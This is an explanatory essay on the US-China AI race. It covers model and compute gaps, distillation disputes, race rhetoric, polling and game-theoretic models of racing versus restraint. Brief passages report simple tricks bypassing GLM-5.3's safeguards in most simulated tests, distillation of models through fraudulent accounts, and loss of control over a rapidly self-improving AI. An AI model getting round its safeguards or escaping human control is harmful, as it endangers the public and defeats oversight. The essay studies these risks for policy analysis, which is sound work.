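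The measured lag depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months on general ability in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but about seven months on reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, and the score then overstates what the model can do on unfamiliar work.

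Old tests can also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. On a composite score by the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek's V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024. By then OpenAI had released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, so DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI's previous generation.

None of these studies measures the two countries directly. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed leaders by Raschka's count, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon does not lack chips, so a gap between open and closed models can come from a company's choices as well as its country's resources. Chinese companies may also have closed models that are better than anything they publish.

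American companies hold models back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If an American company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and its Chinese rival releases its own immediately, the true lead is two months longer than the public one. Outsiders have no good way to measure the lead in private models, which is the one that matters for recursive self-improvement because a company can use a model for research long before selling it.

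Estimates of the overall national gap tend to be larger than Raschka's. Dan Wang, a writer on China's economy, put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026. Graylin put it at two to three months in the spring, down from 12 to 14 months, and took the narrowing as a sign that chip controls were not working. Three months is a reasonable estimate for public general-purpose models at the end of 2026, but the gap is more likely to be over six months on private tests and in cybersecurity.

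### The gap in compute

The American advantage in chips is much larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's best, and half that of a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Measured by total computing power, Huawei's output would be about 4% of Nvidia's.

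The main cause is manufacturing. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's in Taiwan. Huawei plans to compensate by making bigger chips, linking 8,192 of them in a single system, and eventually stacking layers of circuits. But its AI chips will not use stacking until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to start stacking better layers. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until then.

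The 4% figure compares two companies, but China as a whole is better supplied because its firms also use Nvidia chips and rent computers abroad. About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That seven-to-one ratio matches Wang's estimate and is a little below Parrack's. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) calculated from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

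China has plenty of electricity, which American data centres increasingly lack. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reported that China's vast construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more tolerable, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

Bogaart and colleagues also report that the amount of AI compute the world adds each quarter has been multiplying by about 2.5 each year. At that pace, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute has about as much as the leader had two years earlier. Yet Chinese models are only months behind. Good engineering explains some of the difference, since a shortage of chips rewards companies that use them efficiently. The rest comes from how easily knowledge moves from the leader to its followers.

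### Can a lead be kept?

Arbel and Tokson call AI knowledge "leaky". Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept the methods behind its reasoning model o1 secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its pursuers too. They accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depend on factories and skills learned by practice, whereas ideas in AI spread through papers, staff who change jobs, and the models themselves.

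Distillation is the most disputed of these channels. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the expensive research, so the copy costs far less. Distillation is also hard to spot, because the requests look like those of ordinary customers. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of making more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

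On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. American officials have warned that some forms could violate intellectual property protections, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026).

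The Chinese reply is that distillation is common and cannot explain China's best work. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in November, and Graylin agrees that most laboratories practise it on their own models and on one another's. Moonshot attributes the leap in its Kimi K3 model to original changes in architecture. The commentator She Zongming (2026) argued in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column for the Chinese news site ifeng, that copying helps a follower keep up but cannot put it in the lead. He offered K3.1 Pro as proof, since Moonshot built it after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation.

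The timing offers some evidence for each side. Chinese companies released no flagship model for more than two months after those defences went up, and She concedes that many people took this as a confession. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which nearly closed the gap on one index. But Moonshot could have collected training data before the defences were in place, and an original architecture does not rule out borrowed data. According to Reuters, one American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, an account that fits the evidence better.

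In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a new rule on access to chips while American companies were cutting off distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag American ones by up to nine months. That is less than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hoped for in its May paper.

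American companies earn money by selling access to their models, and anyone with access can try to copy them through distillation. A company can prevent this by keeping its best model private, but it then gives up the revenue that pays for the next one, and the model can still be stolen. Arbel and Tokson judge that security at American AI companies is often too weak to stop hackers working for a foreign state.

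### Competition without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson compare an American lead in AI to a lead in any other globally competitive industry. They think it is worth having, but is no reason for the government to stop weighing costs and benefits as it does for medicines or cars. Their argument is strongest against the idea that one country will soon win and end the contest, because a lead of a few months does not look decisive in a field where knowledge spreads this quickly.

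But a competition can be dangerous without a finish line. The nuclear arms race had no finish line and came close to catastrophe more than once. Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that each country's investment looks like a threat to the other, that commanders under pressure will hand too many decisions to machines, and that a state that fears permanent defeat might strike first. So whether "race" is the right word matters less than whether the two governments and the companies behave as if they are in one.

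Supporters of the contest framing can add that a temporary lead is sometimes enough. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company's researchers judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI found something similar. In its controlled test, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

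Superintelligence is the hardest case to square with the claim that there is no finish line. Arbel and Tokson accept that its strategic advantages could be enormous, and a country that had it might keep others from ever catching up. But they answer that a country that hurried to deploy such a system first would be running "toward a brick wall", because nobody yet knows how to make one reliably do what people want.

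## How does talk of a race change policy and public opinion?

Calling AI policy a race changes which decisions look sensible, whether or not the United States and China are racing. The description is a frame, and a person who frames an issue chooses which problem deserves attention, who is to blame for it and how to fix it, often without stating these choices as claims that need proof.

A rule that requires companies to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it can be described as a handicap or as a shared safeguard. An opponent can say that American companies wait a month for the results while DeepSeek releases its model, so American regulators are to blame for the lost time and should drop the rule. A supporter can say that a model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers people in both countries, so the problem is untested models, any developer that skips the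 tests is to blame, and the remedy is to get Chinese companies to test too. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the opponent leaves out that a company can continue its research while testers examine a finished model, and the supporter leaves out that China may not follow.

The race with China came up in California's 2024 debate over a bill called SB 1047. The bill was the first American proposal to require safety tests before the release of powerful models, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation based largely on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

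### What companies have asked for

American technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators at a hearing that if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones.

OpenAI used the argument most systematically in March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the company's submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, put more AI into government and loosen copyright limits on training data. It warned that if companies did not get what they asked for, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke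 wrote in The Wire China that companies have used the same reasoning to ask for energy infrastructure and an end to state regulation.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without it the country would lose the race to China. The ban never became law. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. One of its aims was to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

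Military suppliers used the race argument to sell their products. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

### Interest or conviction?

Most of this record is consistent with either sincere fear or self-interest. An executive who sincerely feared a Chinese lead would also want power stations, data and government contracts, and Transformer accepts that some of these people are true believers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly now manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits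 from the idea of a race, but anyone who believed in it would have made the same investments.

According to Transformer, Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, sought billions in public money in 2017 by warning American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that OpenAI would have to match. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman may have believed a rumour, but no good evidence of such a programme has appeared.

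Companies also disagree about how to win the race, and their positions tend to match their business interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that need those chips, and Amodei said that selling them "is mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but also saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. This pattern suggests that interests shape beliefs, though those beliefs are often sincere.

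US administrations have disagreed in the same way. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in order to beat it. The Trump administration also promised to beat China, but planned to allow some of those sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. So a politician who accepts that there is a race still needs another argument to choose a policy.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, examines that missing argument as it applies to safety rules. He accepts the race for the sake of argument, and argues that deregulation makes sense only if the added speed produces a lasting lead, if rules slow companies down, and if the gain in security outweighs the added danger. He rejects all three assumptions. On the second, he relies partly on studies of environmental regulation, which have generally found small effects on competitiveness. The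 comparison is weak for frontier AI. A month's delay matters little to a car maker, but if a rule delays research as well as release, a month is a third of a three-month lead. His case against a lasting lead is stronger, because knowledge leaks quickly between AI companies.

### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They warned that both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. A developer who believes a rival is close behind has a reason to skip a test, even if the rival is far behind or pursuing a different goal. They wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's announcement of ambitious goals for global leadership, and they looked for other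 ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration.

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had become much more critical. In a passage from *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that also appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI had started as "a fiction" and in important respects was still one. He argued that its stronger versions come almost entirely from the West and that many of their promoters stand to gain through investments or looser rules. Unlike the 2018 warning, this argument depends on China's intentions.

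*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. American officials who believe in a race would speed up AI development and restrict China. Chinese officials would see this as a bid for dominance, and those who favour speed would win the internal argument. Americans would then point to China's response as proof that they had been right about the race.

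There is good evidence for the first stage. Defense Secretary Hegseth and Vice President Vance have both used the race to decide how much danger to accept. Lawfare reported that Hegseth, when ordering the military to adopt AI, stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and that Vance has argued against a pause by warning of enslavement to Chinese AI.

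One anecdote suggests that American talk of a race hurts advocates of AI safety in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Talk of a race also makes cooperation riskier for American politicians. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for joint regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

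There is much less evidence that China has responded by racing too. By spring 2026, after years of such talk in Washington, the Chinese government had made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI project. In the five-year plan published that March, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A secret programme is possible, and Chinese leaders may react more to export controls than to speeches. But so far the talk seems to have hurried the United States without visibly hurrying the Chinese state.

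AI Impacts, a research group, points out that many people can be rushing to build AI even when speed is not the best strategy for their own interests. Someone who says "we must win" to justify endangering others or giving up on coordination is assuming that the incentives reward speed.

### What Americans prefer when they must choose

Most Americans want both an American lead in AI and safety rules. In a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey, reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 79% of adults called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Large majorities of both Democrats (88%) and Republicans (79%) chose the rules. Gallup's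 partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is linked to Eric Schmidt and wants the United States to lead, so it had no obvious interest in this result.

Gallup's question about slower development did not mention China, but the polling firm Change Research included the rivalry in a question to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority still preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. When the firm used milder wording a year earlier, 62% chose "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" and 20% chose fewer rules, according to its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*.

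In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a plurality agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. The pollsters concluded that the Chinese threat could soften support for restrictions. But they asked people to compare two dangers, whereas Change Research asked them to choose between two policies. A voter can fear Chinese leadership more than rapid American development and still want companies to test their models. Even in this poll, only a minority favoured rapid development.

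Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 US adults considered it extremely or very important for their country to be the world leader in AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. A politician could cite the 43% to argue that most Americans do not care strongly about leading, or add the 34% to claim that a large majority care. In the same survey, 36% thought China was ahead in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although measurements show the United States ahead. Warnings about China may have contributed to this mistake, but the survey cannot show that they did.

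Worry about China also seems to have little to do with AI itself. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes from this that the worry comes from broader attitudes to China. If so, a speaker who mentions China in a debate about testing rules brings those attitudes into it.

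*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) used the same survey to ask whom people would trust to manage increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational body or a public-private partnership. People who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to pick the US government or private firms, but were not significantly less likely to pick a multinational body.

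### What the experiments can tell

Polls show what people prefer, but only an experiment can isolate the effect of how an issue is framed. Ideally, it would describe the same testing rule to two random groups and mention China to only one. An early study, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, came fairly close. The researchers gave randomly chosen Americans one of three short news articles. The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, the second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third combined the same risk with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to common humanity. Participants then said whether they supported more military AI and whether they supported cooperation with China.

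Only the Musk article made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The Hawking article also warned of war but had no such effect, so the Musk result may be partly due to the messenger or to chance. Every participant had first read that "an AI arms race is beginning", so the experiment compared arguments about a race and could not measure what happens when nobody mentions one. Support for one of the two policies was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of -0.05).

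Two newer experiments are small, and neither would support a claim about voters at large. In a 2025 pilot, Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences* described a technology to 199 Americans and varied who owned it. When the owner was foreign, support for encouraging the technology's use was about half a standard deviation lower in one analysis, and lower by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in another. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports that, in a pilot with 42 people, reading about an AI-driven conflict raised the estimated chance of a lasting US-China pause from 13% to 19%.

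### What Chinese respondents say

Data on Chinese public opinion about AI are scarce. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two most prestigious, in April 2024. About 85% wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Fewer supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, with 35% in favour and 43% against.

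Elite students do not represent the country, and the participants had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li warn that the answers on regulation and cooperation match the government's position, so some students may have given the safe answer. That doubt applies less to the question about a pause. A seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found that support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. These results suggest that Americans are not alone in wanting rules, but Corvino and Li did not ask whether students would accept slower Chinese progress in exchange for safety, the choice that American pollsters put to voters.

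### Who gains from warnings of extinction?

People who warn of extinction also frame the issue. They present extinction as the problem and reckless developers as the culprits, which makes a halt look like the natural remedy. The Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that such warnings draw attention and regulation away from people whom AI already harms, through surveillance or automated weapons. It contrasts new government task forces on frontier AI with outdated laws on labour and surveillance. This contrast shows that governments neglect present harms, but not that the warnings caused the neglect. The proposed ban on state regulation would have hindered action on both present harms and extinction risk.

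Companies can profit from these warnings. An executive who calls his product dangerous also tells investors that it is powerful. Costly safety rules burden small competitors more, and a joint slowdown could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals for pacing all benefit Anthropic, because they would require competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He also notes that Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay selling shares in the company to the public.

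Karpf's most specific objection is to the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. He expects them to apply for jobs at those companies if they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, but they are hardly independent if the company's funders pay them equally well. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei offered as a precedent, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. This is a good argument for giving evaluators legal authority, which would also make the proposal less convenient for Anthropic. Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan, although Karpf thinks Anthropic is beating OpenAI. Either they saw something in it besides an advantage for Anthropic, or they expected the leading companies to all benefit.

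The charge fits less well when people who give warnings have no model to sell. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would not gain customers from the prohibition it wants, though campaign groups do need donors and attention. Funding doesn't divide the two camps neatly either. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, has close links with Anthropic and funded two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's China policy. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed the funding in its investigation of the race story.

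Support for a pause also varies with the wording of the question. In 2023 the pollster YouGov found 58% to 61% of Americans in favour, depending on the wording. The research institute Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour when it told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the pause letter, whereas YouGov had mentioned more than 1,000, according to Corvino and Li.

The alternative offered to respondents matters even more. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes an online survey that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe. Only 21% chose the ban over mandatory safety standards. The survey described the standards attractively, as guardrails to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons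 or escaping human control, and respondents preferred them to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each cite an accurate figure from the same survey.

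## When does racing make sense, and when does it make everyone worse off?

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known case in game theory, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither defects than if both do. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI. Everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but any laboratory or country that slowed down alone would risk losing the race.

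If that description is right, a promise to slow down means little, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it were certain the other would keep it. But researchers who have modeled the race as a game find that it is a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions. Under others, each side does best to slow down if the other does, or even if the other races.

### Cutting corners to win

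In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a fixed maximum, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which harms every team equally.

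Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Teams keep cutting until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added danger. At that point, called a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, safety in equilibrium equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. Once safety is below 1, doubling either enmity or the number of teams halves it.

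The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a maximum capability of 1.5 and gives the risk of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team can use it to judge when a gamble is worth taking. When all capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on its margin over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level lower than the leader's by more than that margin. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to the margin divided by enmity. With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it runs an 80% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same margin lets it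 cut the risk to 50%.

In the last row of the table, however, the teams are slightly safer when everything is public than when each knows only its own capability. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

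Judging by the model, published estimates of the American lead could encourage haste if they show China close behind. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, so it leaves out how openness can help rivals trust each other to keep them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Even if a country is safer not knowing how capable its rival is, it may still need to know whether the rival is keeping a promise.

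### One choice, three games

A smaller example shows how the same choice can become a different game. Two countries can each race or slow down. Each values its own victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and the other's victory at 1−*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. If only one country races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability *q*. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is *p*, and each is equally likely to win. If both slow down, there is no catastrophe and each is equally likely to lead, so each country's expected payoff is 1−*e*/2.

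A country that races alone can therefore expect a payoff of 1−*q*, and its rival, which slows, can expect (1−*q*)(1−*e*). If both race, each can expect (1−*p*)(1−*e*/2).

| What the two countries do | *e*=0.6, *q*=0.1, *p*=0.2 | *e*=0.6, *q*=0.4, *p*=0.5 | *e*=0.2, *q*=0.4, *p*=0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| You race, rival slows | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| You slow, rival races | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
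| Both race | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Slowing is always best |

With the numbers in the first column, each country does better by racing, whether its rival slows (0.90 against 0.70) or races (0.56 against 0.36). Both therefore race and get 0.56, although each would get 0.70 if both slowed. An agreement to slow would hold only if something outside the game, such as a penalty, made cheating unattractive.

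Raising the two probabilities of catastrophe turns the game into a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. A country now prefers to slow down if its rival does (0.70 against 0.60), but still prefers to race if its rival races (0.35 against 0.24). Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. With these numbers, a country should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than about 52% likely to do the same.

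In the last column enmity is low, and slowing is best whatever the rival does, so no treaty is necessary. But the margin against a racing rival is small, at 0.48 to 0.45. If *p* were 0.46 instead of 0.5, the country would again want to race against a racing rival.

### What the two camps disagree about

Racing against a country that slows down makes sense only if *q* is less than half of *e*. People who see AI as a contest tend to put *e* high and *q* low. People who see it as a coordination problem put *q* much higher, and many also put *e* low because they think even a bad government is far better than extinction. The two camps can therefore agree on this condition and still recommend opposite policies.

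History has examples of both very high and very low *e*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which means that a rival's victory is worse than destruction and so implies an enmity above 1. The paper contrasts this with the physicist Arthur Compton's attitude when scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million, a limit that makes sense only if who wins matters very little compared with human survival.

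*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, expresses the same threshold as a ratio. If a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, compared with nobody building superintelligence, racing alone stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. The post concludes that, by the company leaders' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. But at a risk of 10%, that conclusion depends on *e*. If *e* is 0.6, as in the first column above, the race is still a prisoner's dilemma.

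The post responds to Hunter Ash, an online commentator. Ash argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can own a bomb without using it, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. In his view, a country that discovered a rival's secret success would have no time to retaliate, so restraint fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. By the ratio, that figure holds only for people who think a catastrophe would be no worse than victory would be good. His point about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because in a stag hunt, doubt about a rival's restraint is enough to make a country race.

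A reader pointed out in the comments that leaders may have different stakes than their countries do. An ageing leader who hopes superintelligence will extend his life may value an early victory far more than the public does, and accept more risk to get it.

The example also assumes that slowing down removes all danger. If the chance of catastrophe were still above about one in seven when both countries slowed down, the stag hunt in the middle column would become a prisoner's dilemma again, because each country would do better by racing while the other held back than by holding back too. A case for joint limits therefore needs evidence both that racing is dangerous and that the extra time would make AI safer.

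### When the race takes time, or one side is ahead

A country that races may still lose. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models this. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development, and accelerating improves its chance of being first. Suppose accelerating raises that chance from 50% to 80%, and being first is worth 10 points more than being second. Accelerating is then worth 3 points. If the expected harm is less than 3 points, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, they are in a stag hunt, and both can hold back if each trusts the other.

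Some models let countries choose again each year or so whether to race, until AGI arrives. In many repeated games, players cooperate because they expect to be punished in later rounds if they cheat. But the arrival of AGI ends this game, perhaps before anyone can punish the winner. If countries want to be first more than they fear the danger, they cooperate more easily when AGI seems distant and careful development earns good returns in the meantime. This suggests that an agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) added dangers that accumulate along the way, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, and concluded that they could create conditions for cooperation.

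*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival countries, one of which may start ahead. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing country wins and none if a pausing country wins. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, both fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, its formulas predict a race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, both will pause if they trust each other. Above that, each will pause even if the other races.

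A lead can destroy this cooperation. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, evenly matched rivals can agree to pause. But suppose one of them has a lead large enough to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. The leader would rather pause even if its rival races, because it will probably still win. The laggard would rather race, because the leader's pause is its best chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". It supports part of Anthropic's argument for a long lead, since a country far ahead can be careful and still probably win. But the country behind then has the least reason to join the pause, unless the leader can offer or threaten something that the model leaves out.

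Roussel and colleagues think that mutual restraint is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear a loss of control. Two of the seven work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and a series of government actions that ends with the May 2024 summit in Seoul, before Trump returned to office promising to win the race. Public worry also makes restraint more likely only if it changes what leaders want.

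### The argument that a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to refute the case for racing by starting from its supporters' own assumptions. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions.

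One risk of racing is war. A technology that could overcome every rival would have to defeat their nuclear deterrents, so China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. On this argument, there are only three ways to avoid a serious risk of attack. China might not understand the stakes, but then the United States would not be in a race with China. The United States might try to hide its project, but the data centres would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem either, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to attack.

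Loss of control is another danger, and it is both worse and more likely if AI gives the winner a decisive advantage, as assumed here. The AI would be able to defeat any army, and it would have to improve extremely fast to get that far ahead of every other AI, leaving little time to adapt the methods for controlling it. Even if the project kept control of its AI, the few people in charge would have the same power over their own country as over others. That would make a coup much easier, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

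They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0 (the printed table swaps these two). With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore argue that verification need not be perfect, because both states do so much better if they hold back than if they race.

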